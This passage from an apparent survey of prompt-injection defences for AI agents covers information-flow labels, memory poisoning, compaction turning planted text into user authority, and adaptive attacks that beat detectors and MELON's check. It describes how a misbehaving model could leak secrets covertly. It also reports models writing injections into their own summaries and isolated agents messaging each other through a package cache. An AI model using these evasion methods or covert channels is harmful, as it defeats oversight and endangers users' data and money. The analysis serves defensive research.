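Δ ≤ (*p₁* + *p₂*) / 2

where Δ is half the sum of the differences in probability over all public outcomes. With failure rates of 2% and 4%, for example, Δ is at most 3%. Garby and colleagues checked the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and the proofs apply to the interpreter that actually runs the agents.

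### How small leaks add up

When an interpreter stops a program for breaking a rule, the stop can reveal one bit about a secret, because whether a check blocks the program can depend on that secret. Many systems tolerate this, but the bits add up if the agent can try again. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary retry loop that doesn't track labels, so repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret. Garby and colleagues avoid this in their agent, Randori, by having it test and correct its code on mock data before it writes a final program for the real data.

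Even a single run can leak more than one bit if outsiders see the program's output while it runs. *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (Askarov, Hunt and colleagues) gives the example of a program that counts upwards, publishes each number, and hangs right after publishing the secret, so the last number outsiders see is the secret. Tools that ignore leaks through a program's failure to finish accept this program as secure.

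In their experiment, this method leaked a 32-bit secret in under 6 seconds. They estimated that leaking a credit card number would take 18½ days and considered leaking a 128-bit key infeasible. For a random secret of *N* bits, observing *t* outputs improves the chance of guessing it by at most *t*/2ᴺ. An agent limited to one web request per second would need over a century to count through every 32-bit value, but less than three hours to count through every four-digit PIN.

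LLMbda's theorem compares the results of finished runs, and its model treats tools and data sources as part of the program. A real agent may send ten emails and then crash, and the recipients will still have them. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that a better model would cover interaction with outside tools.

The effects of deliberate exceptions also add up. An LLMbda program can endorse untrusted data, and a second theorem guarantees that no amount of endorsement weakens the protection of secrets. But endorsement does give outsiders more influence over the agent's actions. If a program sorts each email into one of four categories and endorses the answer, the sender controls 2 bits per email, or 200 bits with a hundred emails.

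In the AgentDojo banking tests, Randori had to endorse account numbers and amounts, which have far too many possible values for such a limit to help. Even so, attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. Both came from a task in which the user told Randori to follow the payment instructions in a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Forbidding endorsement blocks that attack, but with one model it also reduced the number of ordinary task runs completed from 36 of 48 to 30.

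When FIDES labels a fixed-format answer, it records the format but not the number of answers so far. Under the rules for joining labels, two yes-or-no answers get the same label as one, so a policy that accepts a single answer could also accept a hundred. *Trident* avoids this problem by keeping a running count of bits.

### A model that leaks on purpose

Most of these systems are designed on the assumption that the model is not malicious. Costa and colleagues treat the model as trusted, though they allow for mistakes, and Shim and colleagues assume that the agent would never leak data intentionally. Even in the FLOWSH tests, the attacker gained control only after planted text had reached the model. None of these experiments involved a model that was itself trying to signal, so most claims about such a model are inferred from the designs.

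A label check at a sink, like other limits on access, works the same way whatever the model's motive. Garby and colleagues prove that a fully compromised model's program can do only what the trusted tools' checks allow. This holds provided that the program contains no endorsements and the developers have labelled the sources and guarded the sinks correctly.

Keeping untrusted text away from the planning model doesn't help if that model misbehaves on its own. It could even make a leak easier, because FIDES treats decisions made in a trusted context as trusted. Under robust declassification, a misbehaving planning model that had read nothing untrusted could email the user's payslip to anyone. The stricter rule that every recipient must be a permitted reader would prevent this. Randori's planning model writes its own endorsements, and Garby and colleagues note that nothing stops it from endorsing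 too freely.

A model that leaks data on its own initiative could also use channels that planted text would struggle to exploit. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* explains that attackers typically exploit covert channels through a Trojan horse, an untrusted program they have introduced into the system. Planted text is a poor Trojan horse for an outsider, because it has to get the model to encode a secret and to do so accurately. A model acting on its own initiative could follow a code consistently, so its choice among 16 links could convey the full 4 bits, compared with about 1 bit for the agents in the browsing experiment. It could also signal through the order of its tool calls or its choice of synonyms in an email it was allowed to send, and neither would look unusual in a log.

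The model would still need a recipient who could observe the signal and knew the code. Such recipients may not be hard to find, since even OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated, exchanged messages through their package service.

Lampson wanted to confine any program, including a hostile one, so his remedies also apply to a misbehaving model. A 40-bit limit holds whatever the model intends, as long as it covers everything an outsider can observe. That condition is hard to meet, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

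## Memory, summaries and messages between agents

Most of the controls described so far last for one run. FIDES labels the contents of one context, Progent's rules apply to one task, and Meta's Rule of Two assumes that a new session starts without anything an attacker planted in the old one. But agents now keep text for much longer by summarizing long conversations, saving notes for later sessions and passing reports to other agents. The next reader may have no record of where the text came from.

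### How a planted sentence loses its label

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes an agent that reads a web page while researching a task. The page contains an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. The agent saves a note about the page in its own words. Weeks later the user asks about backups, and the agent retrieves the note and sends out the list.

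On a long task, the program may also summarise the conversation before the agent saves its note:

| Where the sentence is | What it looks like to the next reader | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Web page, fetched by a tool | A stranger's text | Nothing yet |
| Summary of the conversation | Part of the task so far | The fact that it came from a tool and not from the user |
| Saved note | Something the agent knows | The page it came from |
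| New session | Background for the user's question | The untrusted label on the old context |

FIDES would label the note as untrusted when the agent wrote it. The label helps later only if the memory tool stores it and returns it with the note, because the May 2026 release treated unlabelled data as trusted.

### Compaction and the user's request

When a conversation approaches the limit of what the model can take in, the program compacts it by having a model summarise the earlier turns, then continues from the summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the program inserted the summary as a user message. The code of eight other agent programs does the same.

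This undermines systems like Progent, which derive permissions from the user's latest message. Suppose a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March, and one transaction contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because answering the question doesn't require one. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as the user's request and writes a new policy that permits one transfer to the attacker's account.

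The attacker in this study can write text that the agent reads during a legitimate task, and can also reach files that the program loads later. The attacker knows the defence and the prompt used for summaries, but can't change the software, the models or the user's messages. Fei and colleagues had Progent write a new policy for each request. The agent then completed the second of two tasks in 41 of 60 sessions, compared with 7 of 60 when Progent wrote one policy per session.

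They first ran AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-4o mini as both the agent and the summariser, and GPT-4o writing the policies. When the summary was in the user's position, 16 of 30 new policies named the attacker's account, compared with none of 28 when the same summaries were presented as tool results. In a larger set of 100 cases, attacks succeeded after compaction 31 times with Progent and 33 times without it.

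Newer models write safer summaries, up to a point. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 flagged the planted instruction in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account or address. They rarely flagged an account number that the attacker had written as plain data, as a test with a rent payment shows:

1. The user gives the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says.
2. The notice, which the attacker wrote, states a different account number and contains no instruction.
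3. The program compacts the conversation.
4. The user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

Policies based on the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when GPT-4o wrote them, and in 59% when GPT-5.5 did. Policies based on the user's own messages never allowed it.

Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries can't fully solve this. Let *g* be the probability that a system allows a payment to the account in a genuine notice, and *f* the probability for a forged one. If the system decides from text alone, then

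*g* − *f* ≤ *TV*

where *TV*, the total variation distance, measures how well anyone could tell the two kinds of text apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). If the attacker copies the style of genuine notices perfectly, *TV* is 0, and the system must accept forged notices as often as real ones. Planted instructions are easier to catch because a genuine notice has no reason to address the model.

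### Keeping the user's own words

Under the proposed fix, the agent still reads the summary, but Progent, the permission system, reads only the user's actual messages and the output of any tools the developer has chosen to trust.

1. When a user message arrives, the program attaches a cryptographic tag, computed with a key that the agent can't read.
2. At compaction, trusted code copies the tagged messages word for word and adds another tag covering the whole list in order.
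3. Before Progent writes a policy, a gate checks the tags, the order and the number of messages. If any check fails, the policy allows nothing.

The count matters because an attacker could otherwise leave out a later message, such as one cancelling a payment. Fei and colleagues tested the gate in 40 attacked runs:

| Progent reads | The agent reads | Policies naming the attacker | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
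|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summary | The summary, as a user message | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| The gate's output | The summary, as a user message | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| The gate's output | The summary, as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| The gate's output | The user's messages only | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| The user's request, without compaction | The full conversation | 1 | 2 | 27 |

The attack in the fourth row also succeeded without compaction. Checking takes 0.25 to 0.40 milliseconds per request, so speed is no obstacle. The gate's main limitation is that it protects only what the user has said. If the user asks the agent to pay whatever account the notice gives, the notice still determines where the money goes. The gate treats text that the user pastes in as the user's own, so the phishing prompt used at Anthropic would pass. The gate has also run only on replayed benchmark sessions, not inside a product.

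OpenAI made a simpler change to Codex on 15 October 2026. The model that reviews Codex's actions now receives compaction summaries marked as the assistant's words. The researchers' version of such a filter worked as well as their gate when all records stayed inside one process. When the records passed through a file that the agent could edit, the filter accepted old messages that an attacker replayed, but the gate rejected them.

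Summaries can also create false permission without an attacker. Fei and colleagues cite two reports of this. A Codex user described a summary that recorded the assistant's plan as the user's authorisation, and OpenAI described a model in training that wrote prompt injections into its own summaries. The gate should keep such text out of the policy, but the agent would still read it.

### Memory poisoning

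Saved memories can carry planted text into sessions unrelated to the original task. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways such text gets into memory. An agent may obey an instruction to remember something, follow its standing instructions to save whatever seems relevant, save a summary at compaction, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure.

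The study tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, on 3,240 cases. Each test checked whether the planted text entered memory and, if so, whether it changed the agent's behaviour in a new session.

| | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text entered memory | 34% | 67% |
| Stored text then changed later behaviour | 17% | 65% |
| Both happened | About 5% | About 43% |

The last row comes from multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap probably comes from how they handle memory. HERMES saves more readily and loads its memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent runs a search. HERMES's approach is useful on long projects, and making it work more like OpenClaw would lose some of that benefit.

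Prompt injection filters protect unevenly. The best of four filters caught 84% of attacks that contained explicit commands or triggers, but only 42.5% of those written as ordinary facts, such as a network guide stating that staff normally re-enter their password at a certain address. Retraining three of the filters on memory attacks made little difference. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that planted text could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini save false memories.

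In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed a single planted passage through long series of AgentDojo tasks, using five memory systems. The passage led the agent to do what the attacker wanted in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the system. After a second model refined the wording for each system, the range was 9% to 46%.

The instruction also spread within memory. An agent that acted on it sometimes saved a new note containing it, so deleting the original entry may not be enough. The attack was less effective when memory already contained about 50 ordinary sessions, affecting at most 5.3% of later tasks. But the tasks came in long series, and with one system, Memora, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 45% of the series.

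### Notes that keep the claim and lose the source

A stored note can cause trouble even if it is true and contains no instruction. "The user lives in Seattle" might come from the user or from somebody else, but an agent should update the user's profile only if the user said it. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *When Memory Becomes Authority* that memory systems often save the same sentence in both cases. They tested seven ways of writing memories with seven models, and this happened in 48 of the 49 combinations. The remaining one avoided the error only because it saved none of the unauthorised claims.

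They then gave agents a stored claim and a task that depended on it:

| What came with the claim | Unauthorised actions taken | Authorised tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The source, named in the note's wording | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| A separate label for what the claim may authorise | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The label of the least trusted source in the whole conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |

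Naming the source in ordinary prose helped surprisingly little. The last row shows an extreme case of label creep, in which nearly every memory became unusable. Only the model enforced the label in this test, and GPT-5.4 mini still took 33% of the unauthorised actions with the third kind of note. Code that checks the label before a tool call would be safer.

The labels in the table were correct by design. In a test of the whole process, a model identified the message that supported each memory, and a fixed rule set the label according to who wrote that message. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, while completed tasks went from 139 to 140. The result is promising, but the model that assigns the source reads untrusted text, so an attacker might be able to mislead it. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes a similar method, which labels each memory according to the passages that support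 it.

### Binding a memory to its origin

Another approach, used in *MemLineage* (2026), is to record what each memory derives from and check that record before a sensitive action. Louck describes three ways to disguise a memory's origin. The agent can paraphrase the planted text, a trusted tool can return it, or several planted documents can appear to confirm one another.

Louck's system, TMA-NM, assigns each item an origin based on the channel it arrived through, never on its content. Anything derived from untrusted text stays untrusted, however often the agent rewrites it. Before a consequential action, ordinary code checks the origin of the important value, such as the account number in a payment. If the value came from untrusted memory, two independent trusted sources must confirm it, or the user must approve that exact action. In the backup example, the address came from a web page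 and no trusted source confirms it, so the agent would have to ask the user for approval.

Across eight models, disguised attacks succeeded 68% of the time without a defence, 47% with a defence modelled on *MemLineage*, and never with TMA-NM. On Mem0, a commercial memory system that rewrites what it stores, attacks succeeded in half of the runs without TMA-NM and in none of the 96 runs with it. Each TMA-NM check takes 1.3 microseconds.

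TMA-NM allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. Its main drawback is the demand on the user's attention, because it prompts the user about every consequential action that relies on an unconfirmed outside value. It also depends on correctly labelled channels, and a memory from a hostile source can still bias what the agent tells the user. Louck wrote the versions of the rival defences used in the comparison, so those defences' failure rates are less certain than the weaknesses they illustrate.

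*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) follows much the same principle. Its system stores each note's source and trust level outside the note's text, where the model can't rewrite them. A trusted tool's output gets the lowest trust level of anything the tool read.

### Reports from sub-agents

An agent may hand part of a job to a sub-agent, which has its own context. Anthropic points out that this can protect the main agent. A sub-agent can read a web page and return just a price and a date, much like a quarantined model, so the main agent never sees the page. But developers may let the main agent trust the sub-agent's report more than a raw web page because the report came from their own system. If the report contains free text, the main agent may trust a planted instruction more than if it had read the page itself. Giving the report a fixed format prevents this, though the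 price may still be false.

Instructions can also gain authority when a main agent passes them to a sub-agent. Fei and colleagues observed that in Claude Code, the main agent's instructions reach a sub-agent as a user message. A permission system in the sub-agent would treat them as the user's words, even if the main agent had been following a stranger's text. CoSAI's rule that authority may only narrow when it is delegated limits the damage, because a hijacked agent can't pass on rights it never had.

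### Shared stores and the worm argument

Two agents that read and write the same store can influence each other even if nobody deliberately connected them, as OpenAI's agents did by leaving instructions in a shared package cache. Green argues that personal agents with shared channels provide what is needed for a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself. Such a worm needs a payload that hijacks an agent and an agent that will carry the payload to the next one. In a passage Willison quotes, Green says that these "two halves of a worm" now exist.

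The package cache is better evidence that agents can pass messages to each other than that a message can hijack an agent. The agents were working on similar problems, so the recipients probably had something to gain from the messages, whereas a worm has to turn an agent away from its user's task. The evidence for hijacking comes from OpenAI's alignment team, which found that models will pass on self-replicating prompt injections. As of September 2026, Green knew of no such injections outside testing.

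Whether a worm would spread depends on how many other agents each hijacked agent reaches and what share of them obey it, and nobody has measured either number for personal agents. If each hijacked agent reached 50 others and 1% of them obeyed, each round of hijacked agents would be half the size of the last and the worm would die out. At 3%, each round would be 1.5 times the size of the last and the worm would spread. Memory makes spreading easier, because an agent that ignores the worm's text today may retrieve it next week and obey it then.

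Confidentiality labels alone wouldn't stop a worm, because a copy of a public message reveals nothing private. Under the email policy in the FIDES experiments, an agent that had read only public text could pass the worm on. Requiring a trusted context for every message would block the worm, but the agent could no longer answer strangers unattended.

### Storing labels with the data

These cases suggest a general rule. A system should store labels and permissions with the data, and every component that rereads the data should enforce them. A few systems do part of this:

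| System | What it stores | What checks it later | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate of Fei and colleagues | The user's exact messages, with tags | Code, before each new policy | 0.25–0.40 milliseconds per request |
| Louck's TMA-NM | The origin of each memory | Code, before each consequential action | 1.3 microseconds per check, plus questions to the user |
| The labels of Zhan and colleagues | What each memory may authorise | The model that chooses the action | No loss of completed tasks, but a model has to find each memory's source |
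| FLOWSH | A label on each file | The shell, when a command runs | Task completion 8 to 10 percentage points lower |

No system in the table covers the whole route from web page to summary, memory and another agent. The gate protects permissions rather than memories, and Louck leaves memory shared between agents out of scope. A single component that ignores labels can also make the others ineffective. For example, if an agent copies a labelled note into an ordinary shared document, the next agent receives the text without its label. The safest default is to treat any unlabelled text as untrusted and private. That would also cover memories saved before labels existed, though users would have to approve more actions until someone had sorted through those memories.

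## How the defences perform against adaptive attackers, and what they cost

Progent stopped nearly every attack in its designers' tests on AgentDojo, but Fei and colleagues got past it with planted text that took effect only after the program had summarised the conversation. An attack is adaptive if the attacker fits it to the defence, by studying the design or by trying many versions to see what works. Most of the success rates in earlier sections come from fixed attacks, written before the defence existed.

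### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates security

Let *s(a)* be the probability that attack *a* succeeds against a particular defence. A benchmark with *n* fixed attacks estimates an average:

(*s(a₁)* + *s(a₂)* + … + *s(aₙ)*) / *n*

An attacker who can try many versions cares about the largest value of *s(a)* over every text they could write. That maximum can be close to one even when the average is close to zero. If none of AgentDojo's 629 original cases succeeded, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate of similar attacks would be about 3/629, or 0.5%. But that bound holds only for attacks drawn at random from the same population, and an attacker is free to use others.

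*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Some attacks came from a program that proposes texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the best texts to write the next batch. Others came from a public competition with over 500 participants.

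| Approach | Example | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | Marking untrusted text, or repeating the user's request after it | Above 95% |
| Training the model | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Detecting planted text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Detecting planted text | PIGuard | 71% |
| Running a hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

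On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the prompt changes had held attackers to as little as 1%, and Meta SecAlign's reported figure was 2%.

An attack on MELON shows how knowing a defence's design helps an attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. It raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool calls, because something in the results must have prompted them. The successful attack added a note telling any automated system summarising the file to ignore the instructions above. The agent then followed the planted instructions in the real run and ignored them in the check.

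All twelve defences work inside or around the model, by training it, changing its prompt or looking for signs of an attack. None of them enforces fixed rules on tool calls or tracks where data came from, so these results don't show that Progent or CaMeL would fail. Two of the twelve mainly target jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers for themselves. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for some detectors, the detector's own confidence score. They established that the defences can be beaten, but an ordinary attacker might succeed much less often.

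A defence that survives an automated attack can still fail against human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

### How well newer models resist

Models have become much harder to fool since then. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, succeed about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. According to Shim and colleagues, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails one-sixth as often as a production model from four months earlier.

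An attacker can send a hundred emails for almost nothing, and repeated attempts are much more likely to succeed than a single one. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 in a test on coding agents, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. This was a different test from the one for Opus 4.7, so the two sets of figures can't be used to measure the improvement between the models. If every attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of a hundred would have succeeded 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰, or 99%, of the time. The actual rate was much lower, presumably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

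A model that resists planted instructions may still be vulnerable to planted false data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo with no added defence. The 935 ordinary injections succeeded 0.2% of the time, while 108 new attacks, which corrupt data without giving the model instructions, succeeded 49.1% of the time.

The new attacks exploit tool results that mix facts supplied by a service, such as a comment's author, with text that anyone can write. The attacker imitates the formatting around the trusted facts, so the model trusts the attacker's text too. In a demonstration that worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, the description of a proposed code change contained a fake record of a tool call that returned a harmless version of the code. The agent reviewed that version, described it to the user when asking permission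 to merge, and then merged the malicious one.

### An independent test of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent against an attacker who knew its design. The adaptive attack targeted the language model that writes and updates Progent's rules. It presented the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step to try to get the model to add the necessary permission.

The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that the researchers ran on their own hardware. They used the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments, paired them with every attacker goal, and repeated the study three times.

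| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack, mean | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the standard one. The researchers think the gentler wording, meant to look harmless to the model writing the rules, also made the agent less likely to obey it. If so, the low figure is partly due to a weak attack.

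The workspace results add nothing to the comparison, because no attack succeeded there even without Progent. In the case the researchers traced, the user asked how many appointments they had, and the agent read the planted instruction but only answered the question. Excluding workspace, the mean attack success rates are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

Progent's designers had reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% for their own adaptive attacks, so the two sets of results are consistent. But this test used the same weak model as the agent and to write the rules, whereas the designers had used GPT-4o. It also used a single handwritten attack template. The researchers did not test attacks that a program had optimised against Progent, or attacks that used only tools the agent was already allowed to use. They also work for LaunchSafe, which builds security products on the same principle. The result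 is mildly encouraging, and they describe it as a preliminary data point.

### AutoDojo's automated attacks

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates the attacker and tests ten defences on five models. For each attacker goal, a language model makes six attempts to write a better injection. Its only feedback is how often each attempt worked, and it isn't told which defence it faces.

One of AutoDojo's successes was against PIGuard, which deletes sentences that look like planted instructions. The user asks the agent to pay a bill. In the fixed attack, the bill contains a message to the AI assistant, supposedly from the user, asking for a payment to the attacker's account. PIGuard deletes almost all of that message. AutoDojo's version is a plausible bill for a verification fee of 0.01, with a notice that the payee's account has changed. Nothing in it looks like an instruction to an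 AI, so PIGuard lets it through and the agent pays the attacker.

These are the results with GPT-4o mini in three of AgentDojo's environments:

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Success of the fixed attack | Success of AutoDojo's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
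| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

DRIFT plans the agent's actions in advance and has a model judge any departure from the plan. ROPE blocks a call if an important value in it, such as an account number, came from untrusted content. AutoDojo sometimes scores below the fixed attack because the experiment requires it to write a new attack. A real attacker could use whichever attack worked better.

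Adapting the attack helped most against PIGuard, which depends entirely on recognising suspicious text, and somewhat against DRIFT, which uses a model for part of its decision. It did not help against the other three defences in this test. This fits the idea that persuasive wording does little against a check that doesn't process the text.

Attacks worked better against detectors when the user's request was vaguer. AutoDojo beat PIGuard in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% where the user had told the agent to do whatever some document said. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept attack success at or below 11% for every kind of task, often because their rules for vague requests let the agent read but not change anything.

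Ma and colleagues treat those success rates as lower bounds because six attempts is a small number and, for Progent and DRIFT, the search used a cheaper supporting model than the final test did. Several of the researchers also worked on ROPE, DRIFT or PIGuard.

### Adaptive tests of information-flow control

AutoDojo succeeded against CaMeL in at most 1.8% of cases on any of the five models, and only in the travel environment. Some of the successful attacks probably made the agent praise a particular hotel, which CaMeL was not designed to prevent.

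The attacks on data were harder to stop. With its normal policies, CaMeL still let more than a fifth of them succeed, because the quarantined model returned false values that the program then used. CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks implicit flows, was the only defence in the study that stopped every attack. *Agent Data Injection Attacks* warns that such fine-grained policies are difficult to write and that tracking at this level often prevents useful work.

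Neither study tested FIDES. The FLOWSH tests gave the attacker full control of the model's output. This made them stricter than any search for persuasive wording, because they assumed the search had already succeeded. Such a test makes sense only for defences that don't depend on the model's judgement, which are also the defences that researchers most need a better test for.

### Tasks that change as the agent works

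A defence can also score well by preventing the agent from doing much. *AgentDyn* tests for this with 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. Each task requires the agent to change its plan in response to what it sees and to follow at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. The tasks average seven steps and offer 33 tools, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo.

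| Defence, with GPT-4o | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The attack was fixed, so the right-hand column is weak evidence about security, and the other column is more informative. CaMeL writes its program before the agent has seen anything, so the program can't adapt when a task changes unexpectedly. Progent can change its rules, but the model writing them had trouble choosing permissions from so many tools. Its mistakes accumulated until, late in a task, the rules blocked nearly everything useful. Progent did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, completing 25.0% of tasks, compared with 51.7% without a defence.

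Meta SecAlign, a specially trained Llama model, completed 55.0% of the tasks and limited attackers to a 9.0% success rate. The benchmark's designers consider it the most practical of the defences they tried. But it is also one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, and their attacks on it succeeded 96% of the time. A developer who chooses a defence by its score on fixed attacks could therefore pick one that a determined attacker can easily get past.

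Some of *AgentDyn*'s designers also built DRIFT, but others have since repeated the comparison. In *Evolution Under Fire*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same 60 tasks with GPT-4o mini. The agent completed 27 tasks with no defence, 18 with ROPE, 9 with DRIFT, 3 with Progent and none with CaMeL.

In their tests with a second model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, attacks succeeded in 510 of 560 cases with Progent and 180 without it. This is very odd, because Progent only refuses calls. A refusal can push an agent to try something else, but that doesn't obviously explain why nearly three times as many attacks succeeded. I think a fault in the set-up or the scoring is more likely than a real effect, and somebody should repeat the test.

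The same researchers had GPT-5 repeatedly rewrite the program around the agent, keeping the versions that blocked more attacks without completing fewer tasks. With GPT-4o mini, the version they selected completed 28 of the 60 tasks and cut the success rate of the benchmark's attacks from 50.4% to 3.0%. This is another result for fixed attacks. The researchers then used the same kind of search to find attacks on their own defences. It produced 82 attacks that beat one version of the program while still letting the user's task succeed, and 43 of these also beat all four versions chosen for a further test.

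### What the defences cost

Each row below compares a defended agent with a less protected one in the same test. The models, tasks and attacks differ between rows, so the results can't be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | Who ran the test | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Narisetty and colleagues, under attack | 45% | 27% | Approving new permissions |
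| CaMeL | Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | 67% | 26% | Writing policies for each set of tools |
| CaMeL | Ma and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini | 77% | 53% | The same |
| FIDES | Its designers, GPT-4o | 84% | 50% | Labelling data and setting a policy for each tool |
| FIDES | Its designers, o1 | 84% | 61% | The same |

Defences tend to reduce task completion less on newer or stronger models, but results for the same defence can vary widely. In its designers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Ma and colleagues found a much bigger loss on all five models they tested.

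Extra processing is the easiest drawback to overlook. In the June test, Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, because a model wrote the rules and then reconsidered them as the agent worked. The agent also finished fewer tasks, so each completed task took about 25 times as many calls (15 × 45.2/27.1). CaMeL's designers reported a smaller increase, with 2.8 times as much text going into the models and 2.7 times as much coming out. A survey by Wang and colleagues compared eight defences of several kinds and found overheads of up to three times the processing of an undefended agent. A credential broker or a network filter needs no model calls, but somebody has to build and maintain it.

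Writing policies takes skilled work that benchmarks seldom measure. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on *AgentDyn* because it would have needed extensive policies for each environment. Every tool also needs correct labels, which someone has to revise when the tool changes.

The demand on users' attention is even harder to measure, because most experiments replace the person with a rule. *AgentDyn*, for instance, told its agents not to ask for confirmation. The FLOWSH evaluation counted about 1.2 requests per completed office task, but its simulated approver never made a mistake. Claude Code users approved about 93% of requests, so a design that looks safe with a perfect approver may be much less safe when a busy person handles the requests.

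### Attacks that use only permitted actions

AgentDojo's attackers mostly want something the user never asked for, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a defence works against attackers who know the defence's rules and look for harm that those rules allow.

*NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns a written policy into checks on tool calls. For a banking agent, it produced three rules, one of which allows payments only to people the user has named or paid before. The checks refused all 183 of the attackers' calls that they covered. But a planted instruction can still divert a payment to anyone in the user's payment history, such as someone who once sold the user something.

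Attackers can also work through ordinary requests. Shim and colleagues compared FLOWSEAL with SPR-D₂, a set of written privacy instructions produced by an automated contest in which one model searched for attacks and another improved the defence. The attacks found in that contest leaked 1.9% to 3.0% of the sensitive items, while the three attacks that Shim and colleagues devised themselves leaked 43.8% to 75.6%. The automated search was adaptive, but it kept looking for better ways to ask for the information.

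### Wrong policies in real deployments

A check that works perfectly can still enforce the wrong rule. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a monitor with computer-checked proofs for its core functions, notes that the monitor can't enforce a requirement missing from the policy. A correct rule can also lead to a bad result. If the rule is to take a recipient's address from the company directory, and an attacker has changed the directory, the monitor will approve the attacker's address.

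Benchmarks rarely test for such errors, because the researchers who run them usually write the policies and labels already knowing the tools and attacks. Ma and colleagues, for example, used the policies that CaMeL's designers had written for AgentDojo, and the FIDES experiments used labels made to fit that benchmark. Progent's poor results on *AgentDyn* give some idea of how often a model chooses permissions that are too narrow. Permissions that are too broad are harder to notice, because the agent still finishes its work.

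A more realistic test would start with the policies and labels organisations already use and give attackers time to find harmful actions those policies permit. It would also need real people to answer the approval requests during a normal working day.
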